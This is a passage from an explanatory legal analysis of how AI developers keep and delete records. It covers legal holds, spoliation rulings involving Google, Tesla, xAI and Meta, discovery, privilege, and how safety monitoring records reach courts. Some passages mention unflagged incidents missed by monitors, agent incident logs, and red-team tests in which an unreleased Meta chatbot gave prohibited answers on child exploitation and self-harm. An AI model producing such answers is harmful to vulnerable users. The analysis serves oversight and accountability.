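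If a user died on 10 June after following the chatbot's advice, the family could sue, and the doubled rate would help them argue that the developer should have warned people. If the death occurred in the EU and the developer had signed the code, the developer would have to report it within ten days of learning that the model was involved. The three state laws still wouldn't require a report, because one death from bad medical advice isn't a catastrophe as they define it and probably isn't a loss of control either.

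The state laws become relevant if the card instead gives the rate at which the model helps people who ask how to make biological weapons. Repeating the card's lower figure after 1 June could be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the developer would struggle to defend it as reasonable. The original card would probably remain protected if the developer had tested the model properly. A higher failure rate alone would not be a critical safety incident, since nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

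In the EU, the doubled rate might undermine the developer's case that the risk was acceptable. If so, the code would require the developer to update its report on the model within a reasonable time and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. Under the three state laws, the developer could leave the old card online uncorrected until it released a new or substantially modified model, when it would have to publish a new transparency report.

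## Keeping and deleting records

The developer in the last example would need the conversations behind the March figure to show when its failure rate doubled, and it may well have deleted them by June. Developers delete many records of their models on a fixed schedule, usually for good reasons, and the law requires them to stop only in certain circumstances.

### How long developers keep each kind of record

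How long OpenAI keeps records depends on the product and often on the customer's choices. The periods in the table come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), which the company published after a court ordered it to stop deleting many of these records. The API is the interface businesses use to build on OpenAI's models.

| Service | What OpenAI normally keeps | Did the 2025 court order apply? |
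|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Chats for as long as each user chooses, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Chats for as long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | No |
| API | Logs of inputs and outputs for 30 days | Yes |
| API with a zero-retention contract | No inputs or outputs | No |

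OpenAI can keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons, but the post gives no period for conversations that its software has flagged. Under the policy it published in 2025, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It normally removes other consumer chats within 30 days after the user deletes them, but may keep data for five years if the user lets it train on their chats. Google has kept Gemini app chats for 18 months by default, but can keep them for up to three years if human reviewers have seen them.

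Under a zero-retention contract, which a bank or hospital might insist on, the developer has no stored conversations to review. It can still run classifiers while the model is answering, and Anthropic's terms have let Anthropic keep the results. The customer may also have its own logs. But a developer that says its model behaves well for all customers can't check that claim against old zero-retention traffic.

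Developers publish much less about how long they keep their own agents' transcripts. Anthropic's review in July 2026 found incidents from April, so the company had kept some transcripts for three months. OpenAI could also search millions of past training and evaluation sessions after the Hugging Face attack. Neither example shows that the company had a rule requiring it to keep these records.

Companies also rarely publish how long they keep staff messages, although those messages can be the best evidence of who knew about a problem. An agent's log shows what the agent did. If a researcher posted that log on Slack and a manager replied, the messages would show that both had seen it.

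### Why companies delete, and what they lose

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it and often gives people the right to have it erased. US regulators can also punish a company for keeping too much data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that included keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. Storing billions of conversations also costs money, and hackers can't steal the ones a company has deleted.

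The same schedule can remove evidence about safety, and it removes evidence of the incidents a monitor missed sooner than evidence of those it caught. Suppose a model causes 100 serious incidents in a month and the monitor flags 60 of them. The developer keeps flagged sessions for two years and everything else for 30 days. An investigator who arrives six months later can read the flagged sessions and measure how often the flags were correct, but the records of the other 40 incidents are gone. The investigator therefore can't measure the monitor's recall, the share of incidents it flagged, which is usually more important for judging a claim that incidents are rare.

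A developer that deletes its records also can't measure old traffic again with better tools. Anthropic could check its contractors' unflagged chats only because it still had the raw transcripts.

A developer could keep a small random sample of sessions for longer and remove the names. This sample would be enough to recheck common failures but wouldn't help much with rare ones. If 10 million sessions contain 30 serious incidents, a sample of one session in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of including any of them.

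### When a company must stop deleting

Under US law, a company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a future lawsuit. A lawyer's letter, a subpoena or a death that relatives blame on the product can trigger this duty. Knowing in general that people sue AI companies normally isn't enough. The duty also applies to anyone planning to sue, and often starts earlier for them because they know about the lawsuit first.

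When OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, she had not yet attacked anyone, so a court would probably not have expected the company to foresee a lawsuit. Over the next eight months, OpenAI could lawfully have deleted her conversations on an ordinary schedule. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, once OpenAI had connected her to the account, it could hardly have denied that a lawsuit was likely. OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government suggests that the company kept at least some record of its review.

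A legal hold usually requires staff to stop deleting messages and engineers to switch off automatic deletion in the relevant systems. In a dispute about a model's behaviour, the hold would cover conversations, flags, reviewers' tickets and internal discussions. It should arguably cover the versions of the model and the monitor too, since a newer monitor might score the same conversation differently.

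Some relevant messages may be in employees' personal accounts. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that it had no control over its employees' messages on X because California law bars employers from requesting access to their personal accounts. The judge still ordered OpenAI to produce some of the messages, SDNY Blog reports.

The duty to preserve doesn't normally require a company to create records. According to the law firm Sidley, the New York judge in *Walkie Check Productions v. ViacomCBS* (2023) refused to punish the defendants for failing to record livestreams after they learned a lawsuit was coming. By the same reasoning, a developer probably wouldn't have to start logging its zero-retention traffic just because it expected a lawsuit.

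### Careless and deliberate loss

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what a federal court can do when a company loses electronic records it should have kept. The court must first find that the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and that further discovery can't restore or replace them, as the judge explained in *Woods v. Scissons* (2021). The remedy then depends on the company's intent.

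If the company was careless and the loss harmed its opponent, the court can only repair the harm, for example by making the company pay some costs or letting the jury hear about the missing records. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can draw an adverse inference or decide the case against the company. It then doesn't need separate proof of harm, as Sidley explains in a summary of another New York case. Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence, but the current rule doesn't allow one even for gross negligence.

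In *Castro v. City of New York* (2023), the city's Department of Correction carelessly let its routine deletion schedule erase video of an incident in which, according to the plaintiff, someone punched him in the nose. eDiscovery Today's *Plaintiff Allowed to Present Evidence* (2023) quotes the judge's finding that the department had failed to take reasonable steps, because it never suspended the schedule. The loss had harmed the plaintiff's case, but the judge found no intent to deprive him of the video, so she couldn't tell the jury to assume it would have supported him. A developer that forgot to suspend a 30-day deletion schedule would probably face similarly mild consequences.

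Destroying records can also be a crime. Anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started, faces up to 20 years in prison under Section 1519 of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors charged Cruise under this section over its false crash report.

Following an ordinary deletion schedule is not obstruction. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was convicted under a related law after shredding documents about its client Enron, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The court noted that retention policies are common and that managers may normally tell staff to follow them. However, an employee who hears about an FTC inquiry and deletes review tickets to keep them from the agency could be committing obstruction.

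### Minimum periods in the EU

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep some logs even when nobody expects a lawsuit. Organisations that provide or use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Data protection law can change this period.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

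An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act, so the six-month rule usually won't cover its conversations. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but this helps only with incidents they have noticed.

### Google's deleted chats

The leading US rulings on automatic deletion concern Google. For years, Google automatically deleted many employee chats after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store in 2020. Google kept the same default after the suit and left employees to decide which chats were relevant enough to save.

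In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chats from being used in the lawsuit, and he ordered it to pay some of the other side's legal costs. At the trial that December, he told jurors they could assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, and they decided the case for Epic.

Two other judges criticised the same practice but imposed no penalty for it. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled similarly on online advertising in April 2025. Both had enough other evidence to rule against Google without assuming anything about the chats. Mehta warned that companies that leave employees to identify and save evidence do so at their own risk.

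A court can treat a default setting that deletes messages as deliberate destruction of records if managers leave it on after they should have turned it off. An AI developer would run this risk if its safety staff kept discussing incidents in disappearing chats once it expected a lawsuit.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that its models could reproduce the newspaper's articles. The Times and other news organisations later argued that OpenAI was deleting evidence. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats.

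On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats as well as API output that OpenAI had normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI said the request rested on speculation and conflicted with its privacy promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

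OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end the preservation order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from the duty to save new logs as of 26 September, except those from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the news organisations had listed. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement didn't affect either side's ordinary duties under Rule 37(e).

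In its update that month, OpenAI said the saved data ran from April to September 2025. It presumably starts in April because OpenAI still had chats that users had deleted up to 30 days before the order. The period includes June 2025, when OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, so the order, issued in a copyright lawsuit, may have preserved conversations that she deleted. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

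The parties also argued over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The news organisations first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample, saying that almost all of it was irrelevant to the case, and proposed to search it for relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

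OpenAI had kept these conversations in the normal course of business, so a court could have ordered it to produce them even if it had never had to save deleted chats. A sample this large could also be used to answer many questions about safety, because a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million would appear about 20 times. But the news organisations received the data for a copyright case, under restrictions on how they may use it.

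### The accusation that xAI deleted messages

In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, the AI developer xAI and the social network X, sued OpenAI and Apple over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. In a brief filed on 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of documents relevant to the case.

OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. According to him, senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Musk later told employees to use XChat, X's own messaging service, instead. The former executive says Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, and that executives chose shorter periods for more sensitive information. He doesn't recall anyone telling him to preserve documents,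 although xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

The declaration is strong evidence about the former executive's own exchanges with Musk, which covered xAI's finances and how its chatbot Grok performed against competitors. It is weaker evidence that Musk wanted to make sure nobody preserved the messages, because the former executive inferred this from their interactions and now works for OpenAI.

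OpenAI had also asked xAI and X to admit that their staff had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. According to OpenAI, the companies first objected that the request was irrelevant, then denied the claim, saying they weren't currently aware of any such messages. That denial doesn't settle much, because they couldn't find messages that had already disappeared.

OpenAI asked the court to bar the two companies from using disappearing messages for business, appoint a neutral forensic inspector and consider heavier penalties afterwards. It later requested Musk's messages themselves, and the magistrate judge ruled on that request on 13 May 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) gave the companies until 3 June to produce relevant emails from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts and to finish producing his texts and XChat messages.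 The judge reasoned that Musk controlled those email accounts. He made no finding that anyone had destroyed evidence.

The companies objected to producing Musk's messages. OpenAI replied on 29 May that the companies had produced ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026) reports that X answered that Musk wasn't a plaintiff, that "no one is 'refus[ing] to cooperate'", and that OpenAI should get the emails directly from Tesla and SpaceX. X's answer did not address whether xAI had deleted messages.

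Musk's companies resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026 but continued the case against OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). No court has publicly decided whether xAI's deletions broke the rules. If the former executive is right, the case resembles Google's, except that xAI's leaders told staff to use the disappearing messages.

### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

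On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S running the company's Autopilot software drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data, received an acknowledgement and marked its own copy for deletion, according to forensic evidence described by Electrek (2025).

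In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims' lawyers asked for this file, and Tesla told them it didn't have it. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that about two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the file. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

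In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the computer to see what it held, but the hacker strongly objected because starting it could overwrite the file. That October he searched a forensic copy of the computer, and within minutes he found key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

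Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that anyone had hidden it. He argued that Tesla would have wanted the file, since it showed that the driver had time to react. The victims' lawyers thought the file showed that the car had detected a pedestrian and failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the file intentionally, but ordered the company to pay for recovering it.

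Because the file was recovered, it also wasn't lost in the sense of Rule 37(e), which applies only if nobody can restore or replace the information. The jury still heard about the dispute. In August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and liable for $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla then called the evidence about missing data "highly prejudicial but irrelevant". In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

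A Florida judge in another case was harsher on Tesla, finding in October 2025 that it had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders (CleanTechnica, 2025). The company had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents, photographs and videos that July, almost two years after the first order.

Tesla has appealed the *Benavides* verdict. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to overturn it, arguing that it expands product liability law and awards excessive punitive damages.

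## How monitoring records reach a court

A company's monitoring records still have to reach the people suing it, and then a judge or jury. The chatbot in the earlier example gave unsafe advice about medicines twice as often as its system card stated. Suppose the monitoring team sends a June report of the new rate to six managers and copies a company lawyer. A year later, a patient who fell ill after following the chatbot's advice sues without knowing the report exists.

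### Requesting the report

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can request material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The patient's lawyers can ask for all documents about the model's error rate on medical questions, and the developer must search for them. State attorneys general can often issue a subpoena without first suing, as California did with OpenAI.

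An attorney general can also use a subpoena to check a company's public statements against its internal records. The District of Columbia's attorney general demanded documents on how Facebook enforced its rules against Covid-19 vaccine misinformation because he suspected that its practice didn't match its public claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Must Turn Over Info on Covid Misinformation Enforcement* (2023). Meta argued that the First Amendment and a federal law on stored communications barred the demand, but the D.C. Court of Appeals ruled against it in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (2023). The disputed information concerned public groups, pages and accounts, so the ruling is less useful to anyone seeking private chatbot conversations.

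Companies often object that a request is too broad or too expensive, and the two sides then argue about search terms, dates and whose files to search. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about AI training, the plaintiffs wanted Meta to search the work email and internal chat of four more employees (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Dates matter because old records can show what a company knew. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) describes a case in which the court let discovery about TikTok go back to January 2016, about a year before the app launched. The plaintiffs had argued that TikTok used technology from predecessor products. By the same reasoning, tests of an earlier AI model could be relevant to what a developer knew about its successor.

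Figures extracted from a company's databases for a lawsuit can be wrong too. In February 2026, a federal judge ordered Meta to give plaintiffs updated data on how long people spend on Instagram and Facebook, after state attorneys general argued that Meta had skewed the times downward (Eslinger 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*). That August, Meta also had to produce "collaborator" and "viewer" metadata for dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. Similar metadata might show which of the six managers had opened the June report.

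The developer would probably hand over the report under a protective order, which limits who can see confidential material and how they can use it. The patient's lawyers could question the managers about the report under oath, but they couldn't give it to a journalist.

### Copying a lawyer on the report

The developer might instead claim that the report is privileged because a lawyer received it. A company that claims privilege has to prove it. Federal courts in California look at the primary purpose of a communication that mixes legal and other matters, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in another dispute over Meta's messages. The June report tells managers how the model is performing, and the team would have written it anyway, so adding a lawyer to the address list doesn't protect it. If the covering email asks the lawyer whether the system card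 needs correcting, the developer can black out that question and hand over the rest. In *Kadrey*, the same court confirmed that privilege can cover isolated sentences in a business document.

Labeling a record as legal doesn't necessarily let a company withhold it. In *Discovery Order* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed one of Meta's documents entry by entry. He let Meta withhold what its lawyers had written but made it disclose entries by an employee who wasn't a lawyer. That employee had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but the judge reasoned that the employee "was just implementing a business compliance policy". Many safety reviewers' tickets would fit that description.

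Privilege also protects communications but not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so the patient's lawyers could still ask an engineer under oath what the failure rate was in June.

Investigations run by lawyers get more protection. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers prepare, or direct others to prepare, in anticipation of litigation, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*. It usually covers a lawyer's interview notes, but often not an engineering review that the company would have carried out anyway. After hackers breached the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm hired a security company to investigate, but a court ordered the bank to hand over the report. The bank already had a contract with the same company for similar work, and it had shared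 the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

Facebook investigated apps that might have misused personal data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A magistrate judge ruled that privilege didn't cover the investigation as a whole, but Facebook and its lawyers kept withholding staff emails about it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) found that they had no real argument for withholding the emails and ordered them to pay about $925,000 over their conduct in the case.

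After an incident, an AI developer could run two investigations, one by engineers to find and fix the fault and one by lawyers to assess the company's liability. The retailer Target did this after its 2013 data breach, and a court let it withhold most of the records from the lawyers' investigation. The engineers' findings would still be open to discovery.

### When advice loses its protection

If the parties disagree about whether a document is privileged, a judge can read it privately before deciding. The patient's lawyers might ask for this if they suspect that the crime-fraud exception applies. They would need only a factual basis for a reasonable, good-faith belief that the review may reveal evidence that the exception applies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*.

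They would have to show more to obtain the document itself. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had illegally distributed pirated books, but the exception did not apply because Meta created the disputed document after the alleged crime ended. On that reasoning, a lawyer can confidentially advise a developer about a false claim it has stopped making, but confidentiality is much less secure if the lawyer helps write the next one.

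Boeing lost its protection in a lawsuit that passengers brought over the 737 MAX airliner. In January 2021, the company admitted to prosecutors that employees had deceived the aviation regulator about the plane. Two months later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) required Boeing to hand over unredacted documents under the exception.

### The District of Columbia's order against Meta

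The District sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had deceived consumers about how its platforms affect teenagers. Meta handed over four documents in discovery and then reclaimed them as privileged after the District pointed out that they might contain legal advice. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits in federal court in California.

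The District first argued that Meta had given up its privilege. It pointed to a 2021 public denial by Meta's head of global affairs that the company commissions research and then buries it, and to researchers' sworn testimony that, according to the District, contradicted the documents. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected this argument in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, because neither the executive nor the researchers had disclosed any specific legal advice. Talking about the same subject wasn't enough to give up the privilege. A developer can therefore praise its monitoring in public without losing privilege over a lawyer's memo that criticises it.

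Williams then applied the crime-fraud exception. She found that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, among other things, to limit the company's potential liability. In her view, this gave probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in the California litigation. She stressed in a footnote that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct.

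Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

### Why a federal judge disagreed

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who oversaw discovery in the California litigation, examined the same four documents and, on 12 January 2026, refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from a ruling dated 5 June. That ruling shares wording with the January order and is probably its public version. "MYST" in the table refers to one of Meta's studies.

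| Document | Williams's description | Kang's findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable | Staff ultimately left the wording of the MYST proposal unchanged, and Meta had produced seven versions of the study |
| 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | The hidden messages didn't discuss altering evidence, and earlier versions of the study survived |
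| 4 | Legal advice about a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers saw | Staff had changed the slides, but earlier versions survived |

Kang accepted that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could lose its protection. He found neither here, because anyone could compare the drafts from before and after the advice. He ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions and warned that his reasoning would fail if they did not exist. In a separate order of 18 May, unsealed in June, he again ordered Meta to produce the original slide deck but kept the lawyers' messages about it private, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

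The documents were the same, so the rulings differed mostly because of the law each judge applied. Williams applied a District of Columbia rule that extends the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and she considered advice to obscure liability enough. Kang applied federal appeals court precedent from the western states and treated the alleged wrong as spoliation. Surviving drafts answer a charge of destroying evidence much better than they answer a charge of rewriting research to make it look better in court.

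The standards of proof also differ. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) notes that the District requires probable cause, while some courts, including the federal appeals court Kang follows, ask whether the exception is more likely than not to apply. The difference probably mattered less, since Kang found no destruction.

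He also had more evidence than Williams. He considered sworn statements from the employees involved, which she had declined to do, according to the two groups' brief. The employees' explanations might have changed how she read the messages, but the surviving drafts alone might not have changed her mind.

The groups, which represent businesses and supported Meta, argue that Williams's approach could expose ordinary advice about careful wording. Their concern is reasonable, because lawyers routinely tell staff not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and such advice can make a case harder to prove. When Williams refused to reconsider in January, she added that the messages, if true, were direct evidence of consumer fraud. The groups answered that she hadn't linked the internal advice to any misleading public statement.

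A state judge in Los Angeles agreed with Kang that same month. But in July the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's orders. It said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). It therefore didn't decide which court had the better rule.

### The judge who avoided the exception

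The trial of four states' claims against Meta began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. The presiding judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that a lawyer commenting on ongoing research is generally giving business advice, which isn't privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She added that even when a lawyer's instruction to change research is privileged, a witness may be able to testify about what the research contained before the change.

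MLex (2026) reported that on 25 August she overruled Kang and opened a chat from 7 July 2023 about a presentation for Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. The date and subject match Williams's fourth document. Lawyers had cut figures showing that teenagers saw some kinds of harmful content at 1.5 to 2.5 times the rate adults did. One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want a "paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. The employee also passed on a lawyer's instruction that the presentation should create "no litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or another executive.

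Mosseri testified that this was "news to me". Francesco Fogu, the design director who had worked on the presentation, said that he was eventually allowed to give executives the figures orally and that linked reports still contained them, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Fogu's testimony supports Meta's claim that nobody destroyed the findings, but it doesn't explain why lawyers wanted them off the slides.

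Gonzalez Rogers's approach would make it hard for a developer to hide a lawyer's edits to a monitoring report that staff were still drafting. In September, a federal judge in the same litigation ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

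### Making the record public

A report can reach the other side and the judge without becoming public. If a party files it with a motion about the merits of a case, federal courts in California generally require compelling reasons to seal it, but they require only good cause to seal most papers about discovery disputes.

Judges also dislike sealing more than necessary. In *Kadrey*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to seal four exhibits in full but let Meta request narrower redactions (*Order re Motion to Seal*). In the social media multidistrict litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*.

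Unsealed messages can be damaging out of context. When internal chats in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta became public, one employee's remark that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half" made headlines. According to Fortune (2024), Meta said the state was relying on selective quotes and cherry-picked documents. Publishing the surrounding messages would often be the best way to test such an objection.

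No court appears to have ruled publicly yet on whether to seal the ChatGPT transcripts in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. The shooter is dead, but her conversations may name classmates or relatives, and a judge might worry that releasing them would inspire imitators. A judge could black out those passages and still release the dates of the flags and OpenAI's assessment of them. If the cases move to British Columbia, as OpenAI has asked, Canadian law would apply, and whoever wants secrecy would have to show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative would prevent that risk, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms.

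### Using the record at trial

The June report would probably be admissible against the developer, because US evidence rules generally let a party use its opponent's statements, including employees' statements about their work. An automated flag may need more explanation, because someone would have to show that the classifier works reliably, and the developer could introduce the classifier's false-alarm rate as evidence.

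To prove deception, the plaintiffs must also identify the public claim that the record contradicts. Before the Oakland trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion* that neither side had identified the statements behind the states' deception claims. The judge ordered the states to list them.

One comparison at that trial concerned Take a Break, an Instagram feature that reminds users to stop scrolling. Mosseri had written in a blog post that "more than 90%" of the people who used it kept it on. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Both figures can be true, because the first covers only people who used the feature. If they described the same group at the same time, fewer than two in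 a hundred teenagers would have kept the feature on, which a parent could hardly have guessed from the post.

Mosseri agreed that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure. He said it became irrelevant once Meta turned the feature on by default for teenagers in late 2024, but the states replied that they had already sued by then. Meta settled the next day (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so the court never decided whether the post was deceptive.

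Both sides in a case can cite the same record. The states told the jury that one in five teenagers in an internal survey felt worse after using Meta's apps, while Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positively, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

In New Mexico's trial against Meta earlier in 2026, Damon McCoy told the court about Meta's internal test results from June 2025. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) describes him as a key witness. Meta's testers had tried to get prohibited answers from an unreleased chatbot, which failed about two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation and more than half of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta said these concerns were why it never launched the product.

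These were pre-release tests, so they don't show how often any chatbot gave real teenagers such answers. They also don't contradict a safety claim about a different product. They would be much stronger evidence if Meta had released the same chatbot unchanged and advertised it as safe. They could still help show that Meta knew by June 2025 that such failures were possible, and a plaintiff could ask whether Meta had tested its released chatbots in the same way.

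### Disclosure under the new EU rules

Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a narrower way to obtain a company's records. A model on sale by 9 December 2026 would normally stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modified it.

Under Article 9, a claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The patient might offer the chat transcript and medical records. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. It can also require the developer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The directive's preamble says disclosure can include new documents compiled from existing evidence, so a court might ask for a table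 of monthly failure rates instead of millions of log entries.

The patient must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But Article 10 requires courts to presume some of these points in certain circumstances.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
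| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect |
| Either or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence. But if it withholds the June report after a court orders disclosure, the patient can get a presumption without showing that the developer meant to hide anything. A presumption is much harder to get under Rule 37(e) in US federal courts, which requires proof of intent.

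The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the report on an ordinary schedule before anyone asked for it, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. The patient might still be able to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases. The directive also limits individuals' compensation to certain kinds of harm, such as death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage. A customer whose only complaint is that the system card was wrong would have to use other laws.

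## Employees who report a contradiction

Some employees see records every day that outsiders can usually obtain only through a lawsuit or a subpoena. Suppose an engineer in California works for a large AI developer that has promised in its published safety framework to monitor at least 95% of its internal agents' sessions. A dashboard shows that coverage fell to 60% after a software change two months ago, yet last week an executive repeated the 95% figure in a blog post. Whether the company can lawfully punish her for reporting the discrepancy depends mainly on whom she tells and whether she reasonably believes the company broke a law.

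### Whom the engineer can tell

The table assumes that she has good grounds for that belief.

| Whom she tells | Does the law protect her from retaliation? | What she can show them |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | The dashboard and other records the manager may see |
| The company's anonymous hotline | Yes | The same records, though the details may reveal who she is |
| The board | Probably, because directors have authority over the company's staff | Records that directors may see |
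| California's attorney general | Yes | Confidential records that support her report, including trade secrets |
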